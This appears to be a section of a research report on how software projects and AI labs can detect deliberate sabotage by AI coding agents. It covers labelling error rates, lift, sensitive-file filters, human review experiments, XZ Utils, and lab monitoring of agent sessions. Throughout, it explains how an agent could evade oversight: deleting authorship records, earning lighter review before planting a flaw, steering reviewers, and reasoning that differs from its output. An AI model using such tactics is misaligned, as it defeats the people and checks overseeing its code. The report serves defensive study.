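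A provider could instead keep only hashes of short stretches of code, which would allow matching without storing the text. But anyone who has a piece of code, or can guess it because it is common, can hash it and check for a match. The hashes also wouldn't show what the developer had asked for, which may be the best clue to whether a flaw was deliberate.

Even a complete log contains nothing from models that people run on their own computers. If Maya retypes a model's code exactly, the text will still match the log, but if she changes the names and structure as she types, a search may find nothing. Nobody could then easily distinguish her version from code she wrote after reading the model's suggestion. An agent might also run a program that generates code, and the log might then contain the command but not all of its output.

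If a project uses models from several companies, the evidence is split across those companies' logs. One company's model might write a function and another's might rewrite it, so neither log contains the final text and a search of either could miss the connection. The project would also have to ask each company for help, including any whose model was under suspicion.

An employer can avoid some of this by routing all its agents' requests through its own server and keeping the log there. The log would cover every provider, and the employer could search it without anyone's permission. This works only if the agents can't reach a model by another route and can't change the server's code or delete its records.

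## What do the error rates mean for reviewers when most code is AI-written?

Few projects can search a model provider's logs, so most reviewers have to rely on trailers, detectors and other labels that are sometimes wrong. A label's usefulness depends on its error rates and on how much of the code AI writes.

Suppose a project receives 1,000 changes, and its labelling method flags 90% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 10% of the human-written ones. These rates are illustrative, and most detectors do worse on unfamiliar code.

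| | AI writes 30% of changes | AI writes 90% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written changes flagged | 270 of 300 | 810 of 900 |
| Human-written changes flagged | 70 of 700 | 10 of 100 |
| Total flagged | 340 | 820 |
| Precision | 79% | 99% |
| AI-written changes missed | 30 | 90 |

Both shares are realistic. Developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the code they merged in early 2026, according to DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where the share of pull requests labelled "created-by-ai" rose from near zero to about 90% by April 2026.

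In the 90% project, 99% of the method's flags are right, a higher share than in the 30% project, but flagging every change would already be right 90% of the time. The method shortens the queue for closer review by only 18%, from 1,000 changes to 820, which is little help to a team that can't keep up. The absence of a flag is also weaker evidence that a human wrote the change. AI wrote half of the unflagged changes in the 90% project (90 of 180), compared with fewer than one in 20 in the 30% project (30 of 660).

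Precision can mislead in the other direction where AI content is rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of AI-generated images, calculates the precision of two detectors when only 1% of images are AI-generated. It is 57% for one and 13% for the other, which has a false alarm rate 9.4 times as high. The study therefore advises people to set their thresholds from their own base rate, the share of AI content in what they check. A software project can estimate that share from its own flags, using the correction for error rates described earlier, which *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) also applies.

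### Does a flag make sabotage more likely?

Precision measures the share of flagged changes that AI wrote, but a reviewer looking for sabotage wants to know whether flagged changes are more likely to contain sabotage than the rest. Lift measures this by dividing the chance that the method flags a sabotaged change by the share of all changes that it flags. A lift of 1 means the method does no better than picking changes at random.

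If an agent wrote every sabotaged change and did nothing to hide its authorship, the method would flag 90% of them. The lift would then be 0.90 / 0.34, or 2.6, in the project where agents write 30% of changes, and 0.90 / 0.82, or 1.1, in the project where they write 90%.

Better labelling can't do much about this. A perfect label flags every AI-written change and nothing else, so its lift is 1 divided by the share of changes that AI writes. The maximum lift is therefore 3.3 when AI writes 30% of the changes, 2 when it writes half, and 1.11 when it writes 90%. The imperfect method in the example already reaches 1.10 in the 90% project, so a perfect one would add almost nothing.

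Lift also affects how likely reviewers are to read a sabotaged change when they can't read everything. Suppose they have time to read 200 of the 1,000 changes closely. If they choose at random, each sabotaged change has a 20% chance of being read. If they choose only from the flagged changes, that chance rises to 53% in the 30% project but only to 22% in the 90% project.

### What hiding does to the flagged pile

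Now suppose the agent tries to avoid being flagged, and the method flags only 30% of its sabotaged changes. Sabotage is rare, so the total number of flags hardly changes. In the 30% project, the lift falls to 0.30 / 0.34, or 0.88, which means a flagged change is less likely to be sabotaged than the average change. Reviewers who read 200 flagged changes have an 18% chance of reading any given sabotaged one. This is slightly worse than if they had ignored the label.

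The following counts assume 10,000 changes, of which 10 are sabotaged.

| | Sabotaged changes among the flagged | Sabotaged changes among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30% project, no hiding | 9 of 3,400 | 1 of 6,600 |
| 30% project, hiding | 3 of 3,400 | 7 of 6,600 |
| 90% project, no hiding | 9 of 8,200 | 1 of 1,800 |
| 90% project, hiding | 3 of 8,200 | 7 of 1,800 |

Even when nothing is hidden, nearly every flagged change is harmless. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argues that because real intrusions are so rare, the false alarm rate limits how useful intrusion detection software can be. The problem is worse for a label that only marks code as AI-written, since it isn't designed to separate sabotage from ordinary work.

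The 90% project with hiding is the exception, because reviewers there would do better to read the changes with *no* flag. Seven of the ten sabotaged changes are among the 1,800 unflagged ones, or about one in 257, compared with one in 1,000 overall. This makes sense in a company where agents write nearly everything and are supposed to record it, because a change without a record is an anomaly. But an agent that knew about this policy could leave its label on, and its change would be among the 8,200 flagged ones.

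When AI writes most of the code, an agent has to hide only a little to make the label useless. The lift drops below 1 as soon as the method flags sabotaged changes less often than changes in general. In the 30% project, the agent has to cut the rate at which its sabotaged changes are flagged from 90% to below 34%, but in the 90% project it only has to get below 82%. The label "an AI wrote this" therefore loses most of its value as a filter as AI's share grows, even if labeling becomes more accurate.

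### More specific facts about a change

The best reply to this argument is that a record can include more than whether AI wrote a change. It can also show which model and session produced the change, what the developer asked for, what the agent had access to, and whether a person read the result. Reviewers can use each of these details to group changes even when AI wrote all of them.

"AI" is too broad a category even for predicting ordinary bugs. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain commits that later led to bugs, according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026). The differences between agents are larger. Khosravani and Mockus measured how often projects reverted (undid) commits. Claude Code's revert rate was 1.1%, compared with 1.6% for people in the same projects, while OpenHands' rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.03% for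 people in the same projects. A single AI label would average the agents' rates together. The comparison doesn't show which agent writes better code, because people give them different work and use OpenHands more in new projects where experiments are common.

Meta already sorts changes by more specific facts. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that decides which changes can skip human review. Some AI-written changes come from "runbooks", prewritten prompts for a particular kind of task, such as removing dead code. To qualify, a runbook needs its own 60-day record of no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people. Changes from a qualifying runbook can skip human review if a risk model ranks them among the safest 50%, while a person's change normally has to be among the safest 5%. The changes must also pass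 other checks, including a review by a language model.

Changes that RADAR reviewed had production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes and were reverted at one-third the rate. Since RADAR is designed to choose safe changes, the lower rates don't show that its review made the changes safer. Relying on the 60-day record could also let sabotage through, because an agent could do honest work for two months, earn lighter review, and then plant a flaw.

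Knowing what the developer asked for and what the agent could access is probably more useful here, because it can show that something is out of place. If a developer asked for a fix to the login page and the agent also edited the log scanner, a reviewer can ask why without needing a theory about how saboteurs write code. An agent that had no access to the training system's passwords can't have copied them into its code.

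Suppose the 90% project finds that no human read 320 of its 1,000 changes, that 100 of those 320 came from agents with access to sensitive systems, and that 25 of those 100 went beyond what the developer had asked for. These counts are invented, although the 32% that no human read matches what He and colleagues found at their company. A filter that flags 25 changes in 1,000 can have a lift of at most 40. If those 25 included half the sabotaged changes, the lift would be 20, and a small team could read all 25 in a day or two.

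A filter with a high ceiling can still have a low lift. In a five-day week, a filter for changes made on Tuesdays would have a ceiling of about 5 but a lift of about 1, because we have no reason to expect more sabotage on Tuesdays than on other days. The model version may be no better as a filter until someone finds a flaw. It is mainly useful after that, for tracing.

### Sorting by what the code touches

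A project can also decide how closely to review a change based on what it affects, regardless of who wrote it. Changes to authentication (the code that checks who a user is), training code or monitoring code would get closer review.

Such categories can be narrow enough to help. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) found 675 security-related submissions among more than 33,000 by agents, or about 2%. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found 1,293 in the curated AIDev collection, or nearly 4%. The ceilings on lift are about 50 and 26, respectively. This twofold difference shows how much the ceiling depends on how a project defines "security-related".

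This kind of sorting is also harder for an author to evade. An agent can delete a trailer in a second, but it can't edit the login check without the file appearing in the diff. It can, however, change the login check's behaviour by editing other code, such as a shared library that the check uses. A flaw in an ordinary part of the program would also escape the filter, although it might do less harm.

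Lists of sensitive files have practical problems too. Meta once had experts choose risky parts of its codebase and, during busy periods, held back any change that touched them. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lists reflected the experts' perceptions, needed constant updating, and flagged harmless edits such as a new comment in a risky file. Meta replaced them with a statistical model that uses facts such as the number of files changed, the author's experience with them, and whether the code belongs to a critical service.

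Abreu and colleagues compare their results with random selection, the same baseline used for lift. Holding back a random 10% of changes would catch about 10% of those that cause severe faults. Their results convert to lift as follows.

| Share of changes held back | Share of fault-causing changes caught | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 3.7 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 2.8 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 1.7 |

A language model they trained on past changes caught 1.52 times as many at the 10% level, raising the lift there to about 4.2. For a later version of the risk score, Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents, a lift of 6. All of these lifts, except the older model's at 10% and 50%, exceed the 3.3 that a perfect AI label could achieve in the 30% project.

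But Meta's models were trained on accidents. Large changes by people who don't know the code cause many accidents, whereas a saboteur can make a small change in a file it has edited before. The risk formula in *Assay* (2026), a proposed system for keeping evidence about code, could also miss sabotage. Half of a module's score comes from how often developers changed it in the past 90 days, and half from how many other modules depend on it, each up to a maximum. A log scanner with four recent commits and two dependent modules would score only 0.2 out of 1, although monitoring code is a very attractive target for sabotage. Projects therefore still need to name some files as sensitive, even if those files rarely change and few modules depend on them.

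### Tracing back from one sabotaged change

More detailed records are most valuable after someone has found a flaw. Suppose a company discovers that an agent deliberately made the log scanner skip long lines, and wants to check the 50,000 other changes from the same period. A very large company could produce that many changes in less than a week. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes one where engineers submit tens of thousands of pull requests a day.

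If AI wrote 90% of the changes, a yes-or-no label leaves reviewers with 45,000 to check. At 15 minutes each, that would take one person more than five years. Session-level records might narrow the search much further, first to 6,000 changes from the same model version, then to the 400 of those from the same kind of task, such as speeding up monitoring tools. Reading 400 changes takes about 100 hours, or a few days for a small team.

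Now suppose that 20% of the 50,000 changes have no usable record. If the gaps fall at random, the search finds 320 of the 400 related changes, and the other 80 are among the 10,000 changes without records. The company can read only the 320 and accept missing a fifth of the related changes, or it can read all 10,320, which takes about 2,580 hours, compared with 100 if every change had a record. If there are five more sabotaged changes, the chance that all five have records is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so reading only the recorded changes has about a two-in-three chance of missing at least one.

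Much smaller gaps also add a lot of reading. With 1% of the records missing, a complete search means reading 396 related changes and 500 unrecorded ones, more than double the original 400. The unrecorded changes come from the whole codebase, and the related ones are a tiny part of it, so even a small gap soon leaves more unrecorded changes than related ones. It is also optimistic to assume that records go missing at random, because an agent that planted a flaw may have removed its record too. Investigators can narrow down the unrecorded changes with evidence such as upload accounts, dates and the files involved. If only a tenth of the 10,000 unrecorded changes date from when the suspect model was in use, 1,000 remain.

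Which changes or sessions to search also depends on why the agent sabotaged the code. If something in the model's training caused the sabotage, all 6,000 changes from that version are suspect, and the 400 are only the best place to start. If a malicious web page gave the agent its instructions, investigators need every session that read the page, whichever model was running. If an employee asked for the flaw, they need that employee's sessions. A company can't know in advance which of these it will face, which is a good reason to record several facts about each session.

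Linux developers did a search of about this size by hand in 2021. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them deliberately flawed patches as an experiment on code review. When more bad patches arrived from the university that April, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned further contributions from it and began re-checking its earlier ones. According to comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), about 400 patches were in question, and the official report thanked 85 developers for reviewing them again.

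That search also missed an email address. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) confirmed the findings but added that a visiting student on the team had sent four patches from a Gmail account. The university could supply the missing address because it knew its own students and was cooperating, but investigators could not expect such help from an agent that was hiding.

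### When a flag is wrong

The Minnesota search also shows how suspecting a whole group can harm its honest members. During the review, the kernel's advisory board said that the "vast majority" of the university's patches seemed to be in good faith (Corbet, 2021, *A statement on the UMN mess*). Kroah-Hartman had prepared to remove the patches, and dropped each removal when a reviewer found that the original was sound. Until then, people who had sent honest fixes were under suspicion because of where they studied or worked.

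A detector can also wrongly flag code that someone wrote by hand. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the number of false flags per 1,000 changes falls from 70 to 10 as AI's share rises from 30% to 90%, but only because fewer changes are human-written. The risk to each person who writes code by hand stays the same. Someone who submits 20 hand-written changes a year has an 88% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

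The errors probably aren't independent, since detectors react to habits that a person repeats. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) tested several versions of a detector on 19,445 files written before 2022, so any flag was almost certainly wrong. One version had a false alarm rate of 0.55% overall but 2.21% on C files. Every version had a rate at least three times its average in at least one language. A C programmer could therefore face several times as many false accusations as a colleague, and reviewers couldn't tell this from the overall rate.

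Innocent people also have a harder time defending themselves. In the 90% project, 810 of 820 flags are right, so a maintainer has good statistical grounds to doubt someone who says "I wrote this myself." Yet the method wrongly flagged one in ten human-written changes. Drafts and editing history would help the people who wrote them, but few people keep such records for this purpose.

Maintainers sometimes reject a contribution as AI-written without giving the contributor a chance to reply. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that open-source maintainers had closed as "AI slop", a term for low-quality AI output. They closed most without any comment or review, and some with no reason except that the work looked AI-written. Nobody knows how many of these closures were mistakes. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) warns that stricter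 barriers to contributing could also leave projects with fewer maintainers over time, because projects find future maintainers among strangers who send small fixes.

In a company where everyone uses AI, correctly labeling code as AI-written may do little to lower reviewers' opinion of its author. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but a junior job title lowered both. Nearly all the participants (97.8%) used AI to write code. Butler and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Reviewers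 who had not adopted AI accounted for the lower ratings.

The AI label in the Microsoft experiment also had no detectable effect on how many comments reviewers left. This is reassuring for authors, but it suggests that a label alone may not make reviewers read more closely. Some participants may have missed the label, which was in the commit message. The label also only disclosed AI use, whereas a flag that means "possible sabotage" could harm an author's reputation much more. Projects can reduce this harm by sending flagged changes to a second reader without announcing why, and by never treating a flag as proof of who wrote the code.

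### Marking what people have checked

If AI writes nearly everything, a project could label the changes that a person has checked instead of the changes that AI wrote. Everything else would count as unchecked, whoever wrote it. This fits what open-source maintainers seem to want. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) studied project policies and found that the issue was whether a human author remained accountable, as well as AI use itself.

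The main advantage of this policy is that an agent can't avoid scrutiny by deleting a label. It could escape an AI label that way, but deleting a "checked by Maya" label only makes the change look more suspicious. The agent would have to forge Maya's approval, which is much harder if approvals need a key that it can't use. Calling a change unchecked also isn't an accusation, since it only means that no one has read the change yet.

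But the label is only as reliable as the checking behind it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests. If a silent approval counted as a check, a reviewer could mark a change as checked without reading it. The share of reverted changes didn't rise, but reverts are a poor measure of sabotage, which is meant to go unnoticed. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to monitor which code people no longer read.

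Checks also go out of date. If Maya approves the log scanner on Monday and an agent edits it on Tuesday, her approval no longer applies to the running program. *Assay* ties each claim about a piece of code to the code's exact contents, so when the code changes, the claim becomes stale and someone has to confirm it again. *Assay*'s highest level of scrutiny requires a claim that a person has approved.

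Because agents edit constantly, most checks in a busy codebase could soon be out of date. If a project can read only 200 of every 1,000 changes, the label also doesn't help it choose which 200. The policy is most practical for a small amount of important code. A company could refuse to run any version of its authentication, training or monitoring code that a person hadn't checked, and let agents work more freely elsewhere. Reviewers would then have a short list of changes they must read, and a late check would delay a release instead of letting unread code through.

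## Does review catch sabotage once a change has been flagged?

After a change is flagged, a reviewer still has to find the flaw. Researchers can measure how often reviewers succeed by planting a flaw in some code, asking programmers to review it, and counting how many notice. The experiments described here used ordinary security mistakes, so they test how carefully reviewers read more than how well they resist deception.

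### How often people find a planted flaw

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software professionals, to review about 140 lines of Java. Eighty got a version open to SQL injection, a well-known mistake that lets a user enter database commands in an input field. The other 66 got a version that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative number.

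SQL injection was much easier to spot. Of the 80 people, 52 (65%) found it, but only 14 of the 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. (The paper gives 18% for the second figure, which doesn't match its counts.) Both flaws come from trusting unchecked input, and the same kind of fix removes both, but they differed in whether the reader had seen that sort of attack before.

Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven found the unchecked number. But 45 of 66 people (68%) still couldn't find the flaw, even though they knew the 145 lines of code contained one. An AI label couldn't put a reviewer in a better position, because it doesn't guarantee that there is anything to find.

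*Less is More* (2022) tested how different instructions affect what reviewers find. Its 150 participants read 160 lines of Java with two flaws. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, a method experts have long considered broken.

| Instructions | People | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
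| Look for security issues | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, plus a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, plus a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Asking people to look for security issues raised detection by about 40 percentage points for each flaw, and checklists added little. Several people who weren't asked said they had been thinking about structure and readability. One said they would probably have missed the logged password anyway.

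This is the best evidence that closer review can be worthwhile. Suppose ordinary review finds 3% of sabotaged changes and security-focused review finds 46%, as with the logged password. If a project flags 80% of its sabotaged changes for security-focused review, it would find about 37% of all its sabotaged changes. If the agent hides and the project flags only 30%, it would find about 16%. But these gains depend on the project telling reviewers what to look for, which an "AI-written" flag alone doesn't do.

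The figures may be too high for everyday work. Participants reviewed one short, self-contained change, and the researchers made sure that everything needed to find the flaws was on the screen. A reviewer who sees the same security warning on every change for months may stop responding to it. Both experiments used only flawed code, so they don't measure how often a suspicious reviewer would object to sound code.

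If two readers each had an independent 21% chance of finding the unchecked number, at least one of them would find it 38% of the time. A second reader with the same training as the first probably helps less than that, because people often miss kinds of flaws they have never learned about, and the two readers are likely to have the same gaps. A specialist may be a better choice. Two security engineers who tried the *Less is More* task before the experiment each found both flaws, although two people are too few to give a rate.

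### XZ Utils

The best-known case of sabotage in open-source software got through even though anyone could see which account had written it. In March 2024, it emerged that two releases of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, contained a backdoor that threatened computers accepting remote logins through SSH. The changes came from an account named Jia Tan, which had contributed useful work for more than two years and become a co-maintainer with the right to publish releases.

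XZ Utils had a good record of who wrote its code, and that record was reassuring. But Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, was a volunteer who had been running the project largely alone, and the person who joined him to share the work was the saboteur. Reading the commits would not have been enough to catch the sabotage, because the published releases did not exactly match the repository.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in XZ Utils about five weeks after the first affected release. He found it while investigating why SSH logins were using more processor time than they should, not while reviewing the code. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux distributions, but few systems in everyday use.

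After Freund reported the backdoor, developers could use the account name to review everything else the account had contributed to XZ Utils and other projects, but the name never revealed who was behind the account.

Trust in an author can also change how people judge the code itself. In the Microsoft experiment by Butler and colleagues, the junior job title that lowered ratings also made identical code seem less secure. A coding agent that commits under a senior developer's name would benefit from that developer's reputation.

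One approach is to examine what the code does, regardless of who wrote it. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors when a developer commits code and when a project publishes a release. To limit false alarms, it reports only behaviour that is new and atypical. A trusted name wouldn't help a saboteur pass this check. But an agent adding a real feature also introduces new behaviour, so the tool has to identify atypical behaviour accurately.

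### Do people read more carefully when they know an AI wrote the code?

Developers say they are more cautious when reviewing AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they started with less trust in the AI-written ones, and 61% said they wanted more evidence before approving them. The share who said they would block a pull request if they still had doubts was 19% for human-written code and 44% for AI-written code.

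Few experiments have examined what reviewers do, and most of those did not measure whether an AI label helped anyone find a flaw. The study that looked most closely at how reviewers read code is *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), which tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some sections as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each section appeared with the label for some reviewers and without it for others.

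Readers spent longer on the labelled sections. The difference was negligible for very short pieces of code, but about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one 25-line section. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter eye jumps as a sign of more thorough reading, but the jumps were the same length with or without the label. Many participants nevertheless said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys like Rahman's. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't score whether anyone found them.

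Two other experiments came closer to measuring success:

- Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, had 385 developers accept or reject a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. As Rahman and colleagues summarise the results, an AI label had no statistically supported effect, but people accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex.
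- *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) told one group that the code they were checking came from GitHub Copilot and did not tell the other. According to Rahman and colleagues, the 28 students who took part worked differently when they knew, and did better on some measures. They were repairing code, though, which demands more attention than approving it.

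Butler and colleagues planted bugs in three of their four pieces of code and counted reviewers' comments, but they did not report whether those comments identified the bugs. Some reviewers left no comments on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

The experiments suggest that an AI label alone makes people look a little longer but doesn't make them much better at rejecting bad code. The security instruction in *Less is More* had a far larger effect, so a project would do better to attach a specific question to each flag, such as "Can anything get past this check?", than to rely on the label.

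### Whether anyone has time to look

Good instructions help only if reviewers have time to follow them. He et al. followed 802 developers at a company whose management had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Total pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half.

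As human review became less common, automated AI review filled most of the gap, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

People paid attention to the AI-written changes they got to. Pull requests with the company's AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This resembles the extra seconds in the eye-tracking study, but the company didn't assign its labels at random, so the AI-written changes may have been harder to review.

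Review has also become thinner at organisations that develop AI, where sabotage could do the most damage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 of these organisations. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI got a formal review from a person other than the author, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for the rest.

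In open-source projects more widely, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) warn that agents can introduce security risks into high-impact files faster than people can review them.

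### Why a flat revert rate is poor reassurance

At the company that He and colleagues studied, less human review did not lead to a higher share of reverts. This is modest evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but almost no evidence about sabotage. A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. No one notices a hidden flaw that works as intended, so it doesn't lead to a revert.

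Even sabotage that people discovered would barely affect the revert rate. Suppose a company merges 10,000 pull requests, of which 200 are reverts and 10 others contain sabotage. If nobody finds the sabotage, the revert rate is 2%, the same as it would be without sabotage. If people find and revert all 10, the rate rises to about 2.1%, which nobody would distinguish from ordinary variation.

Growth in output also pulls the revert rate down. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold with AI use while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts made up a smaller share. They also found no sign that developers opened more bug fixes in the 7 or 14 days after merging AI-written code. But the XZ Utils backdoor took about five weeks to come to light, so this check would have missed it too. He and colleagues say that these measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability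 problems.

A company would learn more about how well its reviewers catch sabotage by planting harmless flaws in a test copy of its code, as the experimenters did, and counting how many the reviewers report.

### Automated reviewers

An AI reviewer can read every change, so its value depends on how many sabotaged changes it catches and how often it flags honest ones. If 10 out of 10,000 changes are sabotaged, a reviewer that catches half the sabotage and wrongly flags 1% of the honest changes would produce about 105 alerts, five of them real. A small team could check that many. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of the honest changes, the same five would be among about 1,000 alerts.

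Anthropic has estimated that automated review would have caught about a third of past bugs, but those bugs were honest mistakes. Its other published test did involve saboteurs, but it examined whole models rather than individual code changes. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated auditing agent then examined three of these models and two harmless ones, and identified all three saboteurs without flagging either harmless model.

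The result is encouraging, but it comes from only five models. A method that caught only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about one time in 20, and a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would clear both harmless ones a quarter of the time. The auditors also had an easier job than a code reviewer. They could examine a model's behaviour in many situations, and the models weren't trying to hide anything, whereas a reviewer may see only one change from an agent that is trying to hide something.

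*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% had used it to decide which changes within a pull request deserved attention. Most of them (89%) check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid, which guards against false alarms but not against a flaw that the AI never mentions. If the same model wrote the code and explains it to the reviewer, it might miss its own mistake again, or deliberately steer the reviewer away from a flaw it had planted.

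### What the laboratories do with their own code

The leading laboratories combine code review with monitoring of the agents. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists monitoring of pull requests and automatic monitoring of how its staff use Claude Code among its safeguards. The Claude Code monitoring is "offline", which usually means that it examines work afterwards without delaying it. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also considers routes to harm other than code backdoors, including poisoned training data for future models and a general drop in effort on safety research. Reviewers would find reduced effort especially hard to see in a diff, because no single change need contain a flaw.

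Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it let agents running Mythos Preview work more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, in monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic's latest risk report, from August, covers events up to 15 July (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), so it doesn't cover how the safeguards have performed with the models released since.

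OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to examine each of its coding agents' sessions after it ends, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The monitor checks the agent's tool use and written reasoning, and passes suspicious cases to people. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) adds that the monitor flags attempts to get around security controls. The monitor caught everything that employees had reported on their own, but employees can report only what they notice, so this doesn't show whether it would catch an agent that was trying to avoid notice.

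In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI restored limited access after adding monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* said that the company monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. That same month, the evaluation group METR reported finding gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

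### What the session adds to the code

Both companies' monitoring relies on evidence that a code reviewer rarely sees. For the log scanner, a reviewer can read and test the finished code to see what it does. The agent's session could also show what the developer asked for, whether the agent had read the code that depends on complete logs, and what reasons it gave itself for skipping long lines.

An agent's reasoning can differ from what it delivers. UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage when they took over a research project that earlier steps had already begun to undermine. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, and in most of these its reasoning did not match its output. Someone who read only the output would have missed that warning sign. Outside assessors want this evidence too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models,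 including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Even a single line from the session can help reviewers. The labels in Khojah and colleagues' experiment included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used it. Seven of them treated the prompt as a requirement, looking back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched.

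But written reasoning is useful only while models write down the real reasons for their choices. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write reassuring notes instead. For this reason, OpenAI tries not to grade its models' reasoning during training, but it has sometimes done so by accident. Sessions can also be far longer than the changes they produce, so in practice a model has to read them first and pick out passages for a person to read. A persuasive explanation in the session could also make a reviewer less critical, so there is reason to read the code before the agent's account of it.

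A suspicious session is much stronger evidence of sabotage than a clean session is of honest work. Suppose one change in 1,000 is sabotaged, and a monitor that reads sessions flags 60% of the sabotaged changes and 1% of the honest ones. A flag raises the chance of sabotage to about one in 18, enough to justify an hour of a specialist's time. A clean session lowers it only to about one in 2,500, so someone would still need to read any change to monitoring or training code.
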